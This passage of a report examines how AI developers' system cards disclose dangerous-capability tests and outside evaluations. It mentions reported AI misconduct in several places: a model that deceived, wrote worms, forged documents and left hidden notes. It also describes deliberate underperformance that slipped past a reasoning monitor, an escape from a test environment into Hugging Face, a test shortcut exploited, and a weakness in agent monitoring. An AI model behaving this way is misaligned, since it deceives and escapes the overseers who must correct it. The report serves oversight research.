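- average and best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions;
- how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense;
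- how the developer interpreted the results, including what would have changed its conclusion, how long it had to consider them and who disagreed.

Some of the 28 criteria are mutually exclusive. For example, a test has either human or automated graders, and each type has its own three criteria. At most 23 criteria can therefore apply to one test.

A developer can still withhold sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent organisation and publishing that organisation's statement in the card. They also stress that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could describe a poor test perfectly and score well.

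### The cards of spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. They picked companies whose reporting was already relatively detailed, so their results probably overstate how thoroughly the industry as a whole reports.

For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether each criterion was fully met, partly met or not met, and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the judgements and settled nearly every disagreement by consensus. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing. The process was careful, but all three had helped write STREAM, and only one of them made the initial assessment of the Gemini card.

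| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on fixing laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, part of LAB-Bench | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 | 19 | 26% |

The companies could have improved their cards considerably by copying each other. Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each of the 23 criteria from any of the three cards and found that 16 were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. For example, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology score, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but it left out the human score that both of them included.

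The researchers added the missing expert scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, the original chart showed only that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

No card met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues singled out three of these, noting that no company printed an example question, described its elicitation in full, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The last two are close to what Stein-Perlman had asked for.

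### Two virology scores of 59%

The o3 card also shows how a test's format can hide a model's progress. OpenAI gave o3 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and had it choose a single correct answer to each. o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1, so readers could have concluded that it was no better at solving virology lab problems.

SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In SecureBio's tests using this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

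With four statements, a model that guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of being right in the easier format, where it picks one answer, and a 1 in 15 chance in the harder format, where it must pick the correct combination. In the easier format, a model can also pick the most plausible answer without understanding why the others are wrong. Reed and colleagues thought that o3 and o1 might both have reached the ceiling of the easier format.

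SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the result. It did so in the same card for ProtocolQA, where it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

### Thresholds and human scores in 2026

The 2026 cards from the same three developers can be compared with this baseline on thresholds, human baselines, elicitation, example questions, and results that would overturn the conclusion. The comparison is an informal reading made for this report, not a STREAM score that independent graders have checked.

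OpenAI improved most on the first two items. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a numerical cutoff for each of the four tests for its High biological threshold, the level at which a model could help novices create known threats, and explains where each number came from. For the virology test, OpenAI took the score of the 78th-percentile expert, 30.8%, and wrote: "We round this to 31% as an estimate of the 80th-percentile expert performance".

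| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

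OpenAI now also uses SecureBio's recommended format for the virology questions. Astra's 55.8% is more fairly compared with o3's 44% in this harder format. Comparing it with o3's headline score of 59% would make Astra look slightly worse than o3.

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance. On the tacit knowledge test, which covers practical skills that people rarely write down, the figures work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive answers out of 60. Counting those 16 as successes moves Astra from below the threshold to above it. OpenAI describes the adjusted figure as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio instead left refused questions out of its own virology score, which was 57.8% for a pre-release version. Because OpenAI published both its original and adjusted scores, readers can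 see how much the result depends on how refusals are scored.

Anthropic's September card also gives an average expert score for the virology test, 0.221, which matches OpenAI's 22.1%. Readers can therefore roughly compare the two companies' models, which was harder in 2025, when OpenAI and Google were using an early variant of the questions. The comparison is only rough because Anthropic did not take all its biology scores from the final model.

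Anthropic has also partly answered the complaint that nobody could tell which of its tests mattered. It sorts its automated biology tests by whether they relate to CB-1 (known weapons) or CB-2 (new ones), and says it pays particular attention to the tests that "most strongly inform our overall assessment of risk". It also sets 0.80 as the mark for a notable score on the long planning tasks, though reaching that mark would not necessarily settle the decision.

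Google still relies on comparisons between its own models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, reproduces the conclusion on hacking from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google wrote that the model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the "alert threshold", but not "the levels of uplift required" for a Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines such a level as one at which a model could pose severe risk without further protections.

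The alert threshold is part of a "safety buffer" meant to warn Google before a model reaches the critical level, so the gap between the two levels is especially important once a model has set off the alert. In the passage on hacking, Google gives neither the score that triggered the alert nor the further result that would have put the model at the critical level, so the passage meets neither of the first two items.

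Part of the explanation is that Google divides its evidence among several documents. Google DeepMind summarises results in its model cards and, on its safety website, directs readers to separate reports for "the full results". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* judged that the Gemini 3 Pro documents together made a more serious public case than the model card alone. In the separate report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described how it had used case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement to choose threat scenarios, and admitted that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Someone who reads only the card will miss this useful explanation.

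### When the model beats every expert

Human baselines have also become less informative since critics asked for them. In 2025, readers could reasonably take a score below the expert level as a sign that a model was not yet dangerous. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model that preceded Astra outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had. Comparing Astra's score of 56% with the expert average of 22% helps readers understand how strong Astra is, but it can't help them decide whether the next model is more dangerous.

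OpenAI has responded by developing tests for its higher threshold, Critical, at which a model could either help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human help. Three of the four current tests are new and use unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells carrying a protein from various mammals.

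OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for all four tests, and Astra fell short of each. On the coronavirus test, Astra scored 0.42 and a version without the usual safety training scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The thresholds are much less certain than those based on expert performance. For each of the three new tests, OpenAI wrote, "Setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult." To set those three, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it also used a statistical baseline for the test on viral evolution.

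This hedging is specific and useful, because readers learn that 0.75 is a provisional judgement, not a measured boundary. OpenAI has therefore explained its evidence best for the easier of its two biological claims. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High. With Astra it again accepted that a model might be dangerous, which needs less proof than ruling danger out.

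### Elicitation

OpenAI made less progress on elicitation. It introduced Astra's tests for severe risks by saying staff had tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.) This description of the methods would fit almost any model. OpenAI also warned that test results "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", nearly the same wording as in the o3 card.

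OpenAI described some tests in more detail than others. For one of the Critical tests, which involves predicting how well altered virus shells assemble, it said Astra could use 5,000 labelled examples, programming tools and web search. For an exercise against a real browser and operating system, it said Astra had OpenAI's standard coding software, the Ultra reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (copies of a model working on parts of a task), while experts supervised without offering ideas. OpenAI gave much less detail about the virology test, explaining the grading, the expert sample and the adjustment for refusals, but not the prompts or the number of attempts.

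OpenAI has partly addressed the complaint about single attempts. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how software functions without its source code, it measured success both in one attempt and in the best of four. On a set of machine-learning competitions, it let the model submit up to three solutions and learn from the results. Stein-Perlman's complaint was about AI research tests, so the second change is directly relevant to it.

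Anthropic said in its September card that it had tested the final version of the model unless otherwise noted. But it was inconsistent about which safeguards that version had. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but in the introduction it wrote that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". The difference matters most in biology, because of refusals.

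### Example questions

OpenAI also didn't print a sample question for Astra's biology tests. It described the virology questions as presenting "a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes accompanied by an image", followed by four to ten statements. This description shows the format, but readers can't judge from it how hard the questions are or how closely they resemble the work of making a weapon.

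Example questions matter most when a test is private. The Opus 4 card reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these required the model to recall facts or to reason through a plan. They argue that publishing one example would do little to spoil a test, even though it can end up in the training data of later models, and that if the example might help an attacker, a developer could remove the name of the pathogen. OpenAI redacted examples in a similar way in a biological study it published in 2024.

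OpenAI was more open about a less dangerous subject, Astra's ability to control its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers). The company printed two questions with the reasoning of three models side by side, so readers can see exactly what the test measured. In one, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters, as instructed. OpenAI didn't say why it printed nothing similar for virology, but the most likely reason is security.

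### What would have changed the conclusion

Thresholds for individual tests are not enough to show what would overturn a company's conclusion, because the company still has to combine the results. OpenAI said that Astra exceeded three of the four High thresholds and that the company was "precautionarily" treating the model as High. It added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people "may ultimately change this conclusion", but did not say what result would do so.

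OpenAI did not say how many thresholds a model must cross to count as High. This could soon matter, because OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, which may have become too easy. Of the two tests that would remain, Astra is above the threshold on virology and below it on ProtocolQA. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would consider that enough.

The rule for the Critical level is a little clearer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical because it had crossed none of the four thresholds, so the company would presumably treat a model that crossed all four differently. Again, it did not say how it would treat a model that crossed one or two.

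Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may need to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than follow a mechanical rule. They ask only that it publish in advance the kind of results that would signal a higher risk, with the freedom to revise them later. One of OpenAI's retired tests shows why some freedom is sensible. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some versions worked this out from a setting in the test software with "single_true" in its name. A company that had committed to that test's threshold would have been relying on a flawed measurement.

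Anthropic was more open about its uncertainty than about its decision rule. It wrote of its biological conclusions, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". In November, Mowshowitz asked what would have changed the CB-2 decision, essentially the same question Stein-Perlman had asked 17 months earlier.

On AI research, the two companies' positions are reversed. Anthropic published the score it would expect on CoBench from a model able to replace its research staff, which is 85%. OpenAI has a similar test made up of 41 real faults in its research experiments. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which OpenAI described as "below our indicative threshold for High capability" without saying what the threshold was. Astra would have needed to solve one more problem to pass a threshold of 80%, but seven more to pass one of 95%.

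### Whether the critics brought about the changes

On these five items, OpenAI's explanation of its biology results was clearly better in the Astra card than in the o3 card, with public thresholds, fuller human baselines and a better question format. The improvement came after critics asked for it and matches several of their requests, which supports the responsive account, particularly since the thresholds also make it easier for critics to challenge OpenAI later.

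However, OpenAI mentions neither STREAM nor Stein-Perlman in its biology section, which may have changed for other reasons. SecureBio wrote the virology test and published the harder format as its own recommendation, so OpenAI may have been following the test's maker. Two of STREAM's authors also work for SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models before release, so OpenAI may have heard privately the same advice that STREAM gave publicly. OpenAI also had to adjust for refusals regardless of what critics wanted, because its safety training was making the original scores misleading.

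Secrecy is understandable for some of the items that improved least, since elicitation details can help competitors or attackers and an example question may be hazardous. A company would lose much less by stating what score counts as High on an internal debugging test, and doing so hardly seems dangerous. A company that keeps this threshold private can change it after seeing the next model's score. That fits the defensive account, though OpenAI might also be unsure where the line should be, as it said it was for its new biology tests.

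### Cotra's argument about opaque judgement

By September 2026, some critics wanted more than better explanations of individual tests. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI systems are too high-level for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model repository Hugging Face, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

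Much of the discussion at the time was about having outside organisations check companies' safety claims. Cotra thought this was premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. She would rather see companies and independent investigators produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own views.

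Cotra gives three reasons for openness. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange safety information in private, so they learn from each other's public documents, including system cards, which are often too vague to copy from. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards if they had the evidence, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Publication also lets people judge whether the investigators are incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra admits that full openness is impossible and that METR did not publish the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation.

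The Astra card has more of this kind of evidence than the essay might lead readers to expect. OpenAI reported that, in one comparison, Astra followed instructions about the form of its own reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This makes a low score on a dangerous-capability test less reassuring.

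OpenAI also expanded its explanation on 9 September, six days after the card came out and 16 days before Cotra's essay. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. These changes address the worry that models learn to pass alignment tests. OpenAI didn't say what had prompted them.

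Cotra's criticism applies better to the final decision. OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra despite the findings on monitoring, because the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions in its alignment tests. It also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card does not say what the limit is, though OpenAI planned to share more about its approach in the following months.

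## What cards say about outside testing

A reader who can't check a company's evidence may still accept its conclusion if an outside evaluator has examined the model. Whether that is sensible depends on which version the evaluator tested, how much access and time it had, and whether it could publish what it found.

### From GPT-4 to Fable 5.1

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. OpenAI reported in the system card that they could not, but added that the center had been unable to fine-tune the model and had not tested the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI also warned that taking part in its testing did not mean endorsing its release plans, so it evidently knew in 2023 that readers might take outside testing as approval.

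| Model | Evaluator | Version tested | Access | Time | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Alignment Research Center | Early versions | The model, without fine-tuning | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | An early version | The model | Unclear | Anthropic, quoting Apollo |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Groups that Google did not name | A preview from May | The model, with adjustable safety filters | "A number of weeks" | Google |
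| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | METR and SecureBio | Pre-release versions | Unclear | Unclear | METR and SecureBio, in their own reports |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | METR | A pre-release version | The model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview | Ten business days | METR |

Outside evaluators have gained more say over the text of system cards. METR wrote its own passage in Anthropic's September card and published a separate summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators have also begun to receive information they could not get from the model alone, such as an employee's answers to their questions.

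There has been less change in which version of a model outside evaluators test. As with o1, they usually test one that may differ slightly from the released version.

Google has disclosed the least about its evaluators. Its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention outside testing, and the longer report that June described the testing without naming the groups that did it. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it named the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, among others. The British lawmakers had asked for names three months earlier, so the change is consistent with Google responding to outside scrutiny. However, Google put the names in its launch announcement, which buyers may never compare with the card.

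### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models scheme, meaning they pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model. Apollo put it in situations where deception would help it reach a goal, and found that it deceived people more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

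Anthropic printed Apollo's conclusion in the card: "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic then released a later version. It explained that the early one had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation, a fault it had since largely corrected. In most of its tests, Apollo had also told the model to pursue its goal at any cost, but Apollo's staff doubted that this instruction explained their worst results. Anthropic ran its own similar tests on the final model and judged it much better than the early version and roughly in line with other recent models.

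Critics asked why Anthropic had not sent the final version back to Apollo. Apollo disagreed with part of the explanation, and a retest was the natural way to settle the matter. A second round of tests might have delayed the launch, and Anthropic may have thought the improvement was obvious. But without a retest, readers had only Anthropic's own assessment of the released model, because Apollo had tested an earlier version that was never released.

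Anthropic still deserves credit for printing advice that was bound to attract bad publicity. It stayed open about Apollo's work afterwards, when the defensive account would lead us to expect it to be more guarded. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Apollo had tried early versions and then declined to give a formal assessment, because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic told readers not to treat Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A company that only wanted to use Apollo's name would have been vaguer.

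### Missing names, contracts and conflicts of interest

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of context in 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025. These included OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's for Claude 3, and reports by METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes. The paper scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items. It judged only the reporting, so evaluators who said nobody had reviewed their work and explained why could get full marks for that item.

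| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 |
| Assumptions behind it | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing resources and time | 7 |
| Peer review or other quality checks before publication | 4 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| How the developer chose them, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| What would make the results out of date | 0 |

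No report received full marks for describing access or for describing contracts and conflicts of interest. Three gave some contractual details, but mostly about the people who supplied human baselines rather than the evaluators.

Thirteen of the reports came from developers and mostly described the developers' own tests, so the study doesn't directly measure the sections on outside testing. But the seven reports that outsiders wrote scored only slightly higher, averaging about 1.0 out of 2, compared with 0.8 for the developers' reports. METR's report on o1 scored 0.78, lower than OpenAI's own card for the model. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that evaluators leave out this context because they are short of time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work.

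The evaluators' background matters more now that they have political opponents. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Readers can weigh this criticism more fairly if the evaluators have disclosed such ties, though the ties don't make a test result wrong.

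Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, trace much of the missing information to the contracts between developers and outside assessors. Developers that give outsiders non-public information usually negotiate the terms case by case, and the public rarely sees them. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld.

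The paper proposes four levels of assurance to make the differences clear. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Few readers who see an evaluator's name in a card would guess that its work offered only the lowest level of assurance.

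### METR's reviews and its work inside the companies

METR has examined Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR complete and redacted drafts of a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) got further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

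METR was much more critical of a later report, Anthropic's February risk report. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

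A month later, Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the Fable 5 card, and in August Anthropic introduced CoBench. METR's review may have contributed to that change at least as much as Mowshowitz's newsletter did, since METR's objection came earlier and was more detailed.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also explains that a report can leave out evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. But the company relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, and published only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

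In March 2026, METR began working inside developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a single software setting that could make the company misclassify its agents' activity and so fail to monitor much of it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably not have noticed this.

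The second visit followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI that summer. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first given them. But they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

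Neither assessment tested a new model before release, and a system card for one model has no obvious place for a finding about company-wide monitoring. The same is true of METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. Outside testing has therefore grown faster than the system card sections about it.

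### Promises of independence and the dispute over publishing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) attributes the promises to growing public and political pressure. Break-ins by AI agents that summer had increased that pressure, and Illinois had already passed a law requiring outside audits from 2028, so criticism of system cards was at most a small part of the reason for the promises.

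A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic should meet before embedding evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

The right to publish became the main point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person with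 knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require the information companies guard most closely.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), which recounts the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers if it has made large cuts.

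The right to approve a report gives a company far more power than the right to redact one. Readers can see a blacked-out paragraph, but they may never learn about a report that the company refused to approve.

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as sufficient technical access, computing resources and time, and autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. An evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish lacks autonomy over how its results are presented. Redactions are compatible with that autonomy only if the developer can't use them to change the evaluator's conclusions.

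Charnock and colleagues propose a workable rule under which the developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any cut affected its conclusions. They are less strict elsewhere in the paper, where they list clauses that let a developer withdraw before publication as one way to manage damage to its reputation. A company with such a clause could stop any review that was going badly, so that only reassuring reviews were published.

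Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a separate problem. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic. Accenture, a consulting firm that became an embedded evaluator in September, is a commercial partner. Kalkar and colleagues cite that arrangement as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation.

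### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

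METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

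Most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated progress on Anthropic's combined benchmark score to be 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

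Readers can see how uncertain the benchmark estimate is, but they have to trust METR about the evidence it found more informative. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is believable, since competitors would be interested in how a company speeds up its research. But the same reason would apply to almost any good evidence on this subject, whether embarrassing or reassuring.

METR's access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic wrote in private and in public. In the published version of its August risk report, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From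 figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but leaving out its doubt made the company look more certain than it was, on a point where a small difference mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The omission is some of the clearest evidence for the defensive account at any developer, although it concerns a risk report, not a system card. It became public only because Anthropic showed an outsider the private version and let METR write about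 it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

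The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

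Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can have a good reason to punish employees who handle secrets carelessly, even when the secrets go to a trusted evaluator. But evaluators rely on employees to explain how the company assembled its data and what else to ask for, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. If employees are unsure what they may say, an evaluator could learn less even if the company redacts nothing, and readers of the next card would not know.

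### Where evaluators and companies disagreed

An evaluator's name lends a card too much credibility when readers assume that the evaluator reached the same conclusion as the company. In these cases it did not:

| Subject | Company's conclusion | Evaluator's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The final model behaves roughly like other recent models | Apollo advised against releasing an early version and did not assess the final one |
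| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Its evidence supports its view of the risks from automated research | METR did not find the support adequate |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Risk is low, and research is not yet twice as fast | METR agreed that risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model does not meet the company's threshold for automated research | METR thought it probably could not automate projects lasting several weeks, and did not set out to verify the threshold |

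All four examples come from Anthropic, partly because it has let evaluators publish more of their disagreements. It has named evaluators, described their access, and included unwelcome findings in the evaluators' own words, which is much of what critics asked for. OpenAI has allowed some of the same, while Google mostly discloses only names. A company with no published disagreements may have had none or may have kept them private, so their absence is not reassuring.

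The Mythos 5.1 card carries the greatest risk of giving a company's claims the credibility of an outside tester. METR's finding about projects lasting several weeks is narrower than Anthropic's claim about its threshold, but both appear in the card and point the same way, so a hurried reader could think METR confirmed the company's decision. METR's disclaimer prevents this only for people who read the passage itself.

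Evaluators' criticism also tends to appear late. METR published its review of the February risk report in May and its review of the August report in November. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, customers could read METR's ten-day assessment in the card, but they had to wait nine weeks to read METR's doubts about the threshold.

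## Length, hedged wording and omissions

Anthropic let METR read the private version of its August risk report, so METR could show that Anthropic had left a doubt out of the published one. Most readers have only the published text, but they can compare each card with the next to check for the padding, vague qualifications and missing results that the defensive account predicts.

### How long the cards are

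| Document | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card | March 2023 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 addendum | August 2025 | About 22 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

The figures for the three 2026 cards are the last printed page numbers. The count for Gemini 3 comes from readers and may cover only one of Google's several documents on the model. Counts also vary by version. People usually cite 319 pages for the June card, but Anthropic's 11 June revision ends on page 317. An early count of 77 pages for GPT-5.6 probably refers to OpenAI's preview card.

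Anthropic's June card was four times as long as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), but most of the extra pages covered subjects other than dangerous capabilities. Anthropic spent about 45 pages on biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, compared with about 33 in OpenAI's card. Anthropic's alignment chapter was 119 pages long, while OpenAI spent about 20 pages on similar questions. Anthropic also wrote 90 pages on model welfare and ordinary capabilities, which do not have their own chapters in OpenAI's card.

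Less than three months later, the card for Fable 5.1 was a third shorter:

| Subject | Pages, June 2026 | Pages, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 14 | 13 |
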